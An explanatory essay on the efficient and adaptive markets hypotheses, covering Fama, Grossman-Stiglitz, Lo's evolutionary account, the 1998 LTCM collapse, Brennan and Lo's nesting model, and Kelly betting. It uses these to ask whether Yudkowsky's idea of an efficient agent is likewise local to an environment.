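# The adaptive markets hypothesis: market efficiency as the outcome of evolving strategies, and whether AI efficiency is similarly local

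## What does it mean to call a market or an agent efficient?

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that the prices of traded assets, such as company shares, reflect all available information, so nobody can use that information to earn predictable excess returns. Paul Samuelson and Eugene Fama developed the idea independently in the 1960s, and economists still disagree about whether it is true, as Andrew Lo recounts in *Efficient Markets Hypothesis* (2007). In 2004 Lo proposed an alternative, the adaptive markets hypothesis, in which the efficiency of prices varies with the traders present and the conditions they face. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later borrowed the word "efficient" to describe an agent, human or artificial, whose mistakes an onlooker cannot foresee. Whether an AI system's efficiency also varies with its surroundings is a newer question.

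### Why price changes look random

Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Suppose a share trades at $20 and a public announcement makes it worth $22. Anyone who buys at $20 expects to gain $2, so buyers bid the price up until the gain is gone. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* traces efficiency to this process, which requires competition, fairly free entry and cheap information. Once the price reaches $22, only fresh news can move it, and that news may be good or bad, so price changes become random because many people are trying hard to predict them.

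Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015) gives the argument a mathematical form. In Samuelson's model the next change in price is uncorrelated with earlier changes, and the expected gain is zero. A price series of this kind is a *martingale*: the best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's price. Shares do tend to rise over the years, however, because investors want payment for waiting and for bearing risk. Fama therefore worked with returns in excess of that payment:

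z(t+1) = r(t+1) − E[r(t+1) | Φ(t)], with E[z(t+1) | Φ(t)] = 0

Here r is the return on the share, Φ(t) is the information available at time t, and E[r | Φ] is the return that investors require in equilibrium. The second equation makes the market a "fair game", meaning that the excess return averages zero given the available information, so no trading system based on that information can expect to earn more than the required return.

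A fair game is a weaker condition than a *random walk*, in which successive changes are independent and all come from the same distribution. If a share's daily swings double in size after a turbulent day, its price does not follow a random walk, but the market can still be efficient as long as nobody can predict the direction of the next swing. Fama answered "False" when asked in The Joe Walker Podcast's *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?* whether efficiency means that prices roughly follow a random walk.

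"All available information" is too broad to test at once, so Fama sorted the tests by what Φ contains. Weak-form tests use only past prices. Semi-strong tests add other public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits, and strong-form tests check whether some investors profit from information that others lack. Fama found no important evidence against efficiency in the weak and semi-strong tests of the day, and limited evidence against it in the strong-form tests. Even then, Fama called efficiency an "extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true. The three categories were meant to show at what level it broke down. In the podcast interview, Fama prefers to ask "who is it efficient for?", since a company insider who knows of an unannounced merger can predict the company's share price when almost nobody else can.

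### A test needs a model of risk

Whether an investor has beaten the market depends on what return to expect for the risk they took. The standard textbook model, the capital asset pricing model, measures a security's risk by its *beta*, the sensitivity of its return to the market's return. If the risk-free interest rate is 3% and the market returns 8%, a fund with a beta of 1.2 should earn 3% + 1.2 × (8% − 3%) = 9%. If it earns 11%, the extra two percentage points are its *alpha*, the return above what the model predicts for its risk.

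Those two points may come from skill, luck or mispriced shares. They may also be compensation for a risk that beta doesn't capture, in which case the prices are correct. Fama named this difficulty the joint hypothesis problem, and later, in *My Life in Finance*, described it as the emphasis of the 1970 review. As Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* explains, evidence against the combined claim that markets are efficient and that a particular model describes how prices are set does not show which part is wrong.

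One dispute that Lo reviews illustrates the problem. Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler found in 1985 that New York shares which had done best over three years tended to do worse over the next three, while the losers recovered, so buying losers looked profitable. K. C. Chan replied in 1988 that the expected returns were consistent with efficiency once adjusted for risk with the capital asset pricing model. In 1992 Navin Chopra and colleagues made their own corrections for market risk and firm size, and still found the reversals.

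The joint hypothesis problem does not explain every anomaly, though. Shares that have recently risen tend to keep rising for a short while, a pattern known as momentum. In the podcast interview, Fama counts it among "the embarrassments of market efficiency". The set of shares showing momentum changes too quickly for any plausible change in their risk to explain the pattern.

### The reward for making prices efficient

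The $20 share in the example above reached $22 because traders expected to profit from buying it. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz asked what happens when information costs money and prices leave no such profit.

Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset pays u = θ + ε, where any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε. Traders who pay are informed. The rest see only the price and try to infer θ from it. They cannot do so perfectly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may mean good news or merely a short supply. As more traders pay for the information, the price reveals more of it, and the advantage of having paid shrinks. The market settles where paying and not paying are equally attractive. For traders with risk aversion *a*, that point satisfies

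Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac)

The left side compares the uncertainty of someone who sees only the price with that of someone who bought the information. If *ac* is 0.05, the ratio is about 1.105, so the uninformed face roughly 10.5% more variance. That gap is just large enough to repay the informed for what they spent. It narrows as information gets cheaper and closes completely only when information is free.

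Without the random supply, the price reveals θ to everyone, and each informed trader would do as well by not paying. But if all of them stop paying, the price reveals nothing and it becomes worthwhile for somebody to pay again, so no equilibrium exists. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that a working market has an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", with enough error left in prices to compensate traders for correcting the rest. Lo draws the practical lesson that price efficiency is a matter of degree, like the efficiency of an engine. Engineers may rate a piston engine as 60% efficient, but none of them would run a statistical test to see whether it is perfect.

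Informed traders make their money at other traders' expense. In *Noise* (1986), Fischer Black pointed to *noise traders*, who trade on noise as if it were information. Without them, Black argued, informed traders could trade only with each other, and would often decline because they would suspect that the other side knew something. Noise traders increase trading but also put errors into prices. Whether more of them make prices less accurate depends on the model. In Grossman and Stiglitz's example, extra noise attracts just enough new informed traders to keep prices equally informative. Black expected prices to become less efficient even with the new informed traders, but noted that in Albert Kyle's models more noise traders can make a market more efficient.

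The usual remedy for mispricing is *arbitrage*, buying something where it is cheap and simultaneously selling it where it is expensive. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two identical contracts on German government bonds, one selling for DM240,000 in London and the other for DM245,000 in Frankfurt. Buying the first and selling the second earns an arbitrageur DM5,000 if the prices meet. In textbooks, this trade takes no capital and carries no risk. In practice, the two exchanges require deposits totalling DM6,500, and if the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 before it falls, the arbitrageur must find another DM5,000 or close the trade at a loss. Most arbitrageurs also manage other people's money. Clients who see the loss and do not understand the trade may withdraw their funds just when the expected profit has grown, so arbitrage can be weakest when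 mispricing is greatest.

### Measuring returns, and changes in conditions

The *Sharpe ratio* also recurs in the evidence. It is a portfolio's average return minus the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of the portfolio's return. CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* distinguishes a forward-looking version, which uses expected returns, from a historical one. A portfolio that earns 9% when the risk-free rate is 3%, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

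*Autocorrelation* is the correlation of a series with its own past values. If weekly returns have an autocorrelation of 0.2, then after a week one percentage point above average, the best linear forecast for the next week is 0.2 points above average. Autocorrelation also affects the variance of returns over longer periods. A two-week return has twice the variance of a one-week return if there is no autocorrelation, and 2.4 times the variance if the autocorrelation is 0.2. Lo and Craig MacKinlay used this in 1988 to reject the random walk for indexes of US shares from 1962 to 1985, although they generally could not reject it for individual shares. Such a result is evidence that returns are predictable, but it doesn't prove that the market is inefficient, because the return that investors require may itself vary from week to week. This is the joint hypothesis problem.

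*Long-run growth* is the average logarithm of the factor by which wealth multiplies each period. It can be negative even when the ordinary average return is positive. An investor who gains 50% one year and loses 40% the next has an average return of 5%, but $100 has become $90, a loss of about 5% a year. Which traders end up with the money depends on long-run growth.

All these measures are calculated from past data, which may be a poor guide to the future. A *regime change* is a lasting change in the rules, participants or economic conditions that generate prices, such as the New York Stock Exchange's move from price steps of an eighth of a dollar to decimal prices. A *distribution shift*, a term from machine learning, is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use, as when a program trained to recognise pedestrians in daylight is used at night. A regime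 change usually causes a distribution shift for a trading model, because the model learned from prices produced under the old conditions. But a distribution shift may also occur without any change in the world, for example when the pedestrian detector is moved to another city.

### An agent whose errors you cannot predict

In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky defines an agent as efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. It is epistemically efficient if you cannot predict the direction in which its estimates are wrong, and instrumentally efficient if you cannot think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses.

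Yudkowsky models epistemic efficiency on the short-term price of a heavily traded asset. Someone who claims to reliably and repeatedly predict 10% monthly moves in the shares of large American companies is almost certainly mistaken, and Yudkowsky asks for at least as much doubt about anyone who claims to out-guess an efficient agent. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he enjoyed Super Mario, even though the people selling to him also know about the game.

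Market prices don't involve choosing among plans of action, so the companion uses chess to illustrate the instrumental form. When a move by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen looks bad to an ordinary player, the player should look for what they missed. Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to most people, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish. Being slightly better than you would not make an opponent efficient relative to you, because you could still correctly recognize some of their blunders.

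Efficiency in this sense is different from accuracy. Suppose one forecaster's estimates are each 30% too high or 30% too low, and you can't tell which, while another's are always 2% too high. The second forecaster is far more accurate, but you can improve on those estimates by correcting for the 2%, so only the first is efficient relative to you. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with advanced aliens who estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The aliens' estimate will be off, but we can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

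Black proposed calling a market efficient if price is more than half of value and less than twice value, and judged that almost all markets meet this standard at least 90% of the time. The factor of two was a guess, but *Black was right*, a paper from the investment firm CFM, supports it with evidence that markets trend over months and drift back over several years. Someone who knew the true value could predict the drift back, but Black argued that every estimate of value is noisy, so nobody can be sure how far the price is from value, and a slow enough correction is hard to trade on.

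Market prices lose their predictable errors because people profit by removing them. Errors last where nobody can profit from correcting them. Arbital gives the example of a company whose share price jumps when it dismisses its chief executive. Many investors had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake, but they had no way to make money by correcting it. Yudkowsky instead argues that a superintelligent agent is efficient because of its ability, since it could have done any reasoning you use to predict its errors. That is plausible for an agent that can think of everything you can, but much less obvious for a system that acquired its skill from a particular body of data.

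The claim has exceptions even for markets. Yudkowsky and Soares mention friends who made good money by foreseeing what the COVID lockdowns would do to share prices before other traders did. Conditions were unfamiliar, and for a few weeks some outsiders could predict errors in some of the world's most closely watched prices. Yudkowsky's definition specifies an observer and a domain but not a time, which leaves open how long efficiency lasts and under what conditions.

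## What does the adaptive markets hypothesis claim?

Lo's *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004) argues that the efficiency of prices depends on who is trading, what they are competing for, and how well their habits suit current conditions. Lo wanted to settle a dispute between defenders of efficient markets and behavioural economists, who study how people actually make decisions. The defenders pointed out how hard it is to beat an index fund that holds the whole market, while the behavioural economists pointed to mistakes that people make repeatedly.

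Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, give an example from surveys of MBA students at MIT. Offered a sure $240,000 or a 25% chance of $1 million, most students take the sure money. Faced with a sure loss of $750,000 or a 75% chance of losing $1 million, nearly all of them gamble. Combined, the two popular choices give a 75% chance of losing $760,000 and a 25% chance of gaining $240,000. The two unpopular ones give a 75% chance of losing $750,000 and a 25% chance of gaining $250,000, which is $10,000 better either way. Brennan and Lo call this habit of avoiding risk over gains and seeking it over losses *loss aversion*. It seems strange that such consistent mistakes are so hard to profit from, and Lo's explanation starts with where these habits come from.

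### Rules of thumb and changed conditions

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people cannot optimise as economic theory required, because finding the best choice takes more time and computation than they have. Instead they *satisfice*, which means they search until they find something good enough. A house buyer might view nine houses and take the ninth without viewing a tenth.

Simon did not explain what determines when people stop searching. If the buyer stops when another viewing is no longer worth the effort, she must already know how much better the remaining houses are, and in that case she has no need to satisfice. Lo replied that people guess when to stop, see how the guess turns out, and adjust, rather than calculating the stopping point. Those with bad habits lose money and eventually leave the market. If conditions stay stable for long enough, the rules of thumb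 that survive this trial, error and selection come close to the best available.

When conditions change, people keep using their old rules. Lo prefers to call this behaviour "maladaptive" rather than irrational, which is how it looks to an observer who sees only the new conditions. He compares it to a fish flopping on dry land with the same movements that help it escape predators in water.

Some of these rules are far older than markets. The main example in Lo's *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order* (2012) is the fight-or-flight response, which prepares the body to meet a physical threat and suppresses slow reasoning until the threat has passed. This is useful when a tiger is chasing you, but people respond in much the same way to a financial loss, when slow reasoning would help them more.

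Other rules are recent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors bought collateralised debt obligations, securities that pay out from a pool of loans, and relied on credit ratings to judge their safety. Lo cites a fund manager who explained their appeal in April 2006 by noting that a company bond rated AA paid 0.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, while a collateralised debt obligation with the same rating paid 1.1 points above it. Lo suggests that the high ratings and a short history without defaults made investors feel safer than they were, so they took more risk than they intended. He compares them to drivers who speed up when their cars become safer. The economist Sam Peltzman reported this effect for seat belts in 1975. Later studies of ordinary roads disagree about it, but a 2007 study found it clearly among NASCAR racing drivers, whose only aim is to finish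 quickly.

Lo's account makes rationality relative to an environment, much as Yudkowsky's definition makes efficiency relative to an observer. But almost any habit would have been sensible in some past environment, so calling a habit maladaptive explains little without independent evidence of the conditions that produced it. Critics have similarly argued that the whole hypothesis cannot be tested.

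### Species of traders

Lo sorts traders into "species", groups that behave similarly, such as pension funds, private investors, hedge funds, and market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell at quoted prices. He argues that prices reflect as much information as the environment and the mix of species allow. In the market for ten-year US Treasury notes, many species compete for scarce profits, and prices absorb news almost at once. In the market for Italian Renaissance paintings, a few buyers and dealers compete for more plentiful profits, and prices are less efficient. The comparison illustrates the claim but does not isolate the effect of competition, because each painting is also unique and may go decades without a sale.

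In the abstract of a 2005 follow-up, listed in MIT's *Publications*, Lo says that efficiency depends on the number of competitors, the size of the profit opportunities, and how adaptable the participants are. Profits play the part of food. When they are plentiful, they attract traders, whose competition uses them up. Some traders then fail or leave, competition eases, and profits can return. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, factors such as the cost of information and traders' aversion to risk set how much error remains in prices. Lo expects that amount to keep changing as traders come and go.

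In the adaptive markets hypothesis, classical efficiency is the steady-state limit, which a population of traders would reach if its environment stayed constant. A market can therefore look efficient for decades and still be adaptive in Lo's sense. Lo argues that this is roughly what happened in the United States between the mid-1930s and the mid-2000s, when regulation and markets were fairly stable, and he calls the efficient market hypothesis "merely incomplete" rather than wrong. But the 2004 paper does not prove that traders in a constant environment would end up with accurate prices, which depends on whether the traders who gain wealth are also the ones who forecast well.

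### Long-Term Capital Management

Lo's main example of a changing balance between species is the crisis of 1998. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, looked for pairs of similar bonds with slightly different prices. Investors usually paid more for one bond because the other was a little riskier or harder to sell. The fund bought the cheaper bond and sold the more expensive one short, which means it borrowed that bond and sold it, hoping to buy it back for less. It made money if the gap between the two prices narrowed.

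The gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily, owing roughly $25 for every dollar of its own at the start of 1998. A fall of about 4% in the value of its assets would therefore wipe out its own money. The trades paid well for several years. Then in August 1998 Russia defaulted on its domestic government debt, and investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets. The gaps widened, and the fund lost most of its capital within weeks. In September a group of banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

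Shleifer and Vishny had described this danger to arbitrageurs a year earlier. Lo describes the crisis in terms of populations. Before August 1998, hedge funds had profited at the expense of investors who would pay a lot for safety and liquidity. When many more investors suddenly wanted the same thing, they overwhelmed the funds betting against them because they had more money, not because they were better at forecasting bond prices.

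The hypothesis also fits what happened next to the funds trading on such gaps. Their number fell sharply after 1998, as some failed, clients withdrew money from others and fewer new ones opened. By 2004 many had reappeared, because the strategy was earning better returns. A theory in which competition permanently removes each opportunity would not predict this recovery. However, Lo acknowledges that the framework is qualitative. It does not estimate how much arbitrage capital would have kept the gaps from widening, so nobody could have used it in July 1998 to predict that the fund was about to fail.

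### Implications for investors

Lo drew five practical implications. The relation between risk and reward is unstable because it depends on the preferences of current investors, the size of each group of investors, and tax and regulation. The equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares instead of safe assets, should therefore depend on history. Investors who have never lived through a long fall in share prices may accept a smaller premium than those who have.

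Arbitrage opportunities also appear from time to time. Traders use them up, but new ones arise as firms fail, others enter and business conditions change, so markets need not become steadily more efficient. For the same reason, a strategy can stop working and later recover. Lo's example is merger arbitrage, in which traders buy shares in a company that has agreed to a takeover and profit if the deal goes through. It did badly after 2001, when there were fewer takeovers, and Lo expected it to recover when takeovers increased. He also offered a chart of the autocorrelation of US share returns since 1871 as evidence that predictability varies over time.

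The remaining two implications are about survival. First, an investment firm cannot count on a fixed reward for taking a fixed risk, so it needs several skills suited to different conditions and must keep developing new ones. Second, Lo thinks survival is the only objective that matters for explaining how markets evolve. This describes what selection does, and investors should be careful about treating it as advice, because a fund can survive for a long time by charging high fees for mediocre returns, which doesn't help its clients.

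The 2012 paper, written after the financial crisis, has a different list of five, aimed more directly at portfolio managers. The first item is again that the relationship between risk and reward is unstable, and this time Lo supports it with data. For each day from 1930 to 2010, he calculated the return and the volatility of US shares over the preceding 1,250 trading days, about five years. The two should rise together if investors earn more for bearing more risk, but their correlation was −59.9%. Black had explained such a pattern by debt, since a fall in a company's share price leaves it with more debt relative to its value and makes the shares riskier. Lo counters that the pattern is even stronger among companies with no debt. He proposes that a jump in volatility frightens investors into selling, which pushes share prices down until the fear subsides.

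The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each day's five-year window shares nearly all its data with the next day's, and the whole record holds only about seventeen separate five-year periods. The pattern could also arise without any panic. If investors require a higher return when shares become more volatile, prices have to fall immediately to provide it, so the measured return drops just as volatility rises.

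Lo's 2012 list also includes the claim that exchanges can measure and manage efficiency. Alpha may shrink to zero as others copy a strategy, or settle at a level where the strategy's risks keep further imitators away. The list also covers how to invest when conditions change. Lo recommends diversifying across countries and sources of risk, because the share prices of American companies move together more closely than they once did, so spreading money over 500 of them gives less protection. He also suggests setting a target for risk and letting the holdings vary. When shares have a volatility of 20%, a portfolio with 60% in shares gets a volatility of 12% from them. In late 2008, when an index of expected volatility reached 80%, the same holding implied 48%, and keeping to 12% would have meant cutting the shares to 15% of the portfolio. This rule may well suit one investor, but if a great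 many follow it, they will all sell after volatility jumps and add to the fall in prices that Lo attributes to frightened investors.

### Earlier and later versions

Comparisons between markets and ecosystems predate 2004. Brennan and Lo mention the speculator Victor Niederhoffer, who in 1997 described dealers as herbivores, speculators as carnivores, and floor traders and distressed investors as decomposers. The hypothesis grew out of *Frontiers of Finance*, a 1999 review by Lo and the physicist Doyne Farmer. According to its abstract in MIT's *Publications*, markets, instruments, institutions and investors evolve together under economic selection, and financial agents compete and adapt, but not necessarily optimally. The review described this research as just beginning. In 2002, after the collapse of technology shares, Lo gave a talk that combined the evolutionary view with Simon's satisficing,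 and the 2004 paper named the combination.

Lo's 2017 book, *Adaptive Markets*, brought the argument to general readers. Its subtitle, "Financial Evolution at the Speed of Thought", refers to how much faster ideas can change than genes, since a trader can drop a bad idea in an afternoon or test it in imagination without risking money. Advisor Perspectives' *What We Can Learn from Andrew Lo's Adaptive Markets* (2017) notes the book's refrain that "it takes a theory to beat a theory". By this account, the efficient market hypothesis has survived much contrary evidence because its critics offered no replacement. In an interview about the book, Eastwood's *Why financial markets behave like living organisms*, Lo still recommends index funds to people with little time or expertise. He also says that researchers cannot test the adaptive view just by writing down a formula and running regressions.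 They would have to study a market's whole population, as ecologists do, and economics is not yet set up for that.

The 2024 book *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, by Lo and Ruixun Zhang, develops the hypothesis mathematically. Much of the mathematics starts from the model that Brennan and Lo published in 2011.

### A model of adapted behaviour

The model is about reproduction. As an example, suppose a large population of animals live for one season and nest either in a valley or on a hill. In a sunny season, the valley's shade lets every parent there leave three offspring, while the young on the hill die. In a wet season, the valley floods and only parents on the hill have surviving offspring, again three each. Each season is sunny with probability p, regardless of the weather the year before. Each animal nests in the valley with probability f, which its offspring inherit.

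Suppose p, the probability of a sunny season, is 0.75. An animal maximizes its expected offspring by always choosing the valley, which gives it 2.25 on average. But if the whole population does this, the first wet season kills all the young. Suppose instead that 100 animals have f = 0.75, so 75 choose the valley and 25 choose the hill. They leave 225 offspring in a sunny season and 75 in a wet one. Over three sunny seasons and one wet one, the population multiplies by 2.25³ × 0.75, or about 8.5.

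What counts over many generations is the average logarithm of these factors, the same measure as the long-run growth of an investor's wealth:

growth per generation = ln 3 + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The slope of this expression with respect to f is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = p, so the population grows fastest when it nests in the valley exactly as often as the sun shines. With p and f both at 0.75, growth is about 0.54, which means the population grows by roughly 71% a generation. Brennan and Lo prove that the type with the best f comes to dominate the population and that the others' share shrinks exponentially.

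Psychologists have long called this behaviour *probability matching*. When people guess the tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, many guess heads on about 75% of tosses. They are right 62.5% of the time, but would be right 75% of the time if they guessed heads on every toss. Experimenters have also reported matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates. In the model, inheritance and weather are enough to produce matching without any intelligence.

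The result depends on every nest facing the same weather. If each nest had its own independent chance of sun, a large population could nest entirely in the valley and grow by a factor of 2.25 every season, and selection would favour the choice that is best for the individual. Brennan and Lo call shared risk *systematic* and independent risk *idiosyncratic*. The hedge funds of 1998 faced a systematic risk. Each had chosen a trade that looked good by itself, but so many had chosen similar trades that a single shock caused losses at all of them.

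Exact matching also depends on the payoffs. If a tenth of the valley's young survive a flood, Brennan and Lo's general formula gives a best f of 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83. If a quarter or more survive, every animal should nest in the valley. Brennan and Lo suggest this may explain why experimenters find matching in some settings and not in others.

If the climate then changes so that p falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the animals still nest in the valley 75% of the time, and growth drops from 0.54 to about −0.013. A population that had been growing by 71% a generation now shrinks by a little over 1%. A naturalist who arrived after the change would see most of the animals nesting where floods are most likely, and might well conclude that they were irrational.

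How quickly the population recovers depends on what other types it contains. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) add a few animals that already have the new best f to the same model. In the nesting example, these animals have an advantage of about 0.55 in growth per generation. If they start as one in a million, they need about 25 generations to become half the population, and each further tenfold reduction in their starting share adds about four more. If there are none, selection cannot help, because it can only spread behaviour that some animal already has. Brennan and Lo make the same point in a footnote and take it to show that mutation and sexual reproduction are important.

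Lo and Zhao find that learning changes this. If the badly adapted animals close a fixed fraction of the gap each generation and pass on the improvement, the population adapts even if none of its members began with the right behaviour. Traders also learn, and the 2004 paper relies on learning as much as on selection. Brennan and Lo address learning in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012), where intelligence means any ability that raises reproductive success. Such an ability uses resources, so selection may stop short of perfect rationality when more of it would take too many. This gives a formal answer to the old question of how Simon's satisficers know where to stop. They don't have to work it out, because those who put too much or too little effort into thinking leave fewer descendants.

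The 2011 model supports the behavioural part of Lo's argument. It shows how a habit that suits one environment can persist for some time after the environment changes, even though it then looks like a mistake. But the model has no prices. A valley nest yields three offspring in the sun however many animals nest there, whereas a cheap bond becomes less cheap as more people buy it. The animals also do not forecast or trade, so the concept of market efficiency does not apply to the model. Extending it to a market would require replacing offspring with wealth and making the payoff to each choice depend on how many others make it.

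## Does competition for wealth weed out bad forecasters?

Unlike Brennan and Lo's animals, traders compete for wealth, and the prices they trade at depend on what other traders do. Economists have long argued that this competition makes prices accurate, because traders who forecast well take money from those who forecast badly, and as they grow richer their forecasts influence prices more. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this the *market selection hypothesis*. Lo's view of efficiency as the steady state of a constant environment relies on this hypothesis, although learning could also help make prices accurate.

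The argument began with firms in 1950, when Armen Alchian pointed out that they survive by making profits, whether through calculation or luck, and only have to do better than their actual competitors. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his comparison with a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists may assume firms maximise profits because those that don't lose resources. Paul Cootner applied the idea to share prices in 1964, arguing that any group of consistently better forecasters would accumulate wealth and bring prices closer to true values.

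Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if economists use natural selection to justify assuming profit maximisation, they should model the selection itself. The simplest such model for traders is a betting market.

### How betting moves wealth

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and its price is q. A trader who believes that the probability of heads is p, and that p is greater than q, should expect to gain by buying. But if she stakes everything she has, the first tails ruins her. *Kelly betting*, named after John Kelly's work of 1956, means staking the fraction of wealth that maximises long-run growth:

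fraction staked on heads = (p − q) / (1 − q)

If p is below q, she instead stakes (q − p)/q on tails. A heads contract and a tails contract are together worth a dollar, so a Kelly bettor in effect divides all her wealth between heads and tails in proportion to her beliefs. Brennan and Lo's animals divide themselves between valley and hill in the same way.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what happens when everyone bets like this. Suppose two traders have $100 each. Ann believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and Ben believes 50%. Their bets balance at a price of 0.55. Ann stakes $11.11 on heads, Ben stakes $9.09 on tails, and the winner takes both stakes. If the coin lands heads, Ann then has $109.09 and Ben has $90.91.

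For any number of Kelly bettors, where trader i holds a share w(i) of the total wealth and believes p(i), the rules are

price q = sum of w(i) × p(i)

new w(i) = w(i) × p(i)/q after heads, or w(i) × (1 − p(i))/(1 − q) after tails

The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth. The second rule is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. A statistician who gave Ann and Ben equal chances of being right would raise Ann's to 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or about 0.545, after one head. That is exactly Ann's new share of the money. The price moves as if one Bayesian were learning about the coin, although neither trader has changed their beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with randomly chosen beliefs. After 15 tosses with 10 heads, the richest traders were those who believed the probability of heads was about two thirds.

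They also prove a limit on how much less accurate the price can be than any one trader. A forecaster's *log loss* on a toss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual result, so it is large when she thought the result unlikely. Over any sequence of tosses, the total log loss of the price exceeds that of trader i by at most ln(1/w(i)), where w(i) is her starting share of the wealth. If the gap were any larger, she would end up with more money than the market contains. With two equally rich traders, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, however long the sequence and whatever the results.

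The guarantee requires everyone to bet by Kelly's formula. A Kelly bettor will come to dominate others who forecast no better than she does. But she may also win the money of people who forecast better and size their bets badly, which would make the price less accurate.

### The price after a long calm

Suppose Ann is right and the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Each head raises the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by a factor of 1.2, and each tail cuts it by a factor of 0.8. The average change in its logarithm is

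0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per round

Ann takes ln 10/0.0201, or about 114 rounds, on average to build a tenfold lead. At that stage, Ben still has about a 13% chance of being ahead by luck. After 1,000 rounds, Ann's lead is typically around 560 million to one, and the price is effectively 0.6.

Now the coin turns fair, so Ben is right. The logarithm of Ann's lead falls by about 0.0204 a round, and Ben needs about 986 rounds to catch up. For roughly the first 840 of them, the price stays above 0.595. Anyone with money could buy a tails contract for about 40 cents that pays $1 half the time, an average gain of 25%. Ben buys them, but he starts with almost nothing. If the calm had lasted 10,000 rounds, catching up would have taken nearly 10,000 more. Under pure selection, prices take longer to adjust to a change when the previous conditions lasted longer.

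This is consistent with the guarantee, which compares the price with the best single trader over the whole record. Over the 2,000 rounds, Ann and Ben do about equally well, and the price does about as well as either. But a forecaster who switched from 0.6 to 0.5 at the right moment would have had a log loss about 20 lower.

New money shortens the wait. If a newcomer who knows that the coin is fair arrives with 1% of the market's wealth, she catches up with Ann in about 225 rounds. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) applies a similar remedy to computer programs that combine the forecasts of several "experts". Its *fixed-share* rule reweights the experts after each result, as the market does, and then moves a small fraction of every expert's weight to the others. If Ann and Ben each give the other 0.1% of their money after every round, neither can end a round with less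 than 0.1% of the total, so Ann's lead can never exceed 999 to one. After the coin changes, the two then take at most about 340 rounds on average to become equally wealthy.

The transfers make the price less accurate while the coin still favours heads, because the money Ann gives Ben keeps pulling it below 0.6. This raises the log loss by up to 0.001 a round, about a twentieth of the difference between Ann's forecasts and Ben's. If they hand over 1% instead, the average wait falls to at most 225 rounds, but the added loss rises to as much as 0.01 a round, or half the difference. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) gives a general limit on the rule's extra loss. For 2,000 rounds with one change and a transfer of 0.1%, this limit is about 9.6, compared with about 20 when nobody hands over anything.

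The best rate depends on how often the coin changes, which nobody knows in advance. According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), the limit on the extra loss grows in proportion to time unless the rate is well chosen. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) uses a version of fixed share to detect changes, adapted to lose as little as possible before the change. A learner deciding how much old data to use faces much the same trade-off.

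When new traders enter a market, or clients spread their money over several funds, the effect is similar to taxing rich traders to support poor ones. Many gamblers and investors also use *fractional Kelly* betting, staking only a fixed fraction λ of what the Kelly formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting with a revised belief, λp + (1 − λ)q, which lies between the trader's own belief p and the price q.

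If Ann and Ben each stake a fifth of the Kelly amount, Ann's lead after 1,000 rounds is about ten to one on the average path, and Ben takes roughly 400 rounds to catch up after the coin changes. But Ann built the same lead in 114 rounds with full bets, so smaller bets also make the price slower to become accurate. In a simulation with 100 such traders and a fair coin, the price never settled at 0.5 but followed a moving average of the tosses. Each toss counted 4% less than the one after it, so a toss from 17 rounds earlier had about half the influence of the latest.

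### When accurate forecasters survive

Ann and Ben never spend their winnings, and both have the same attitude to risk. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that the outcome depends heavily on these assumptions. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarises their finding that if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of wealth eventually own everything. If no trader maximises it, the winners need not be the most accurate forecasters.

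For example, suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on the 60% coin. A trader who knows the true probability but is twice as risk-averse as a Kelly bettor splits her money about 55:45 between heads and tails. A Kelly bettor who wrongly believes the probability of heads is 58% splits his 58:42. His split is closer to the 60:40 that grows fastest, so his wealth relative to hers grows about 0.4% a round despite his worse forecast.

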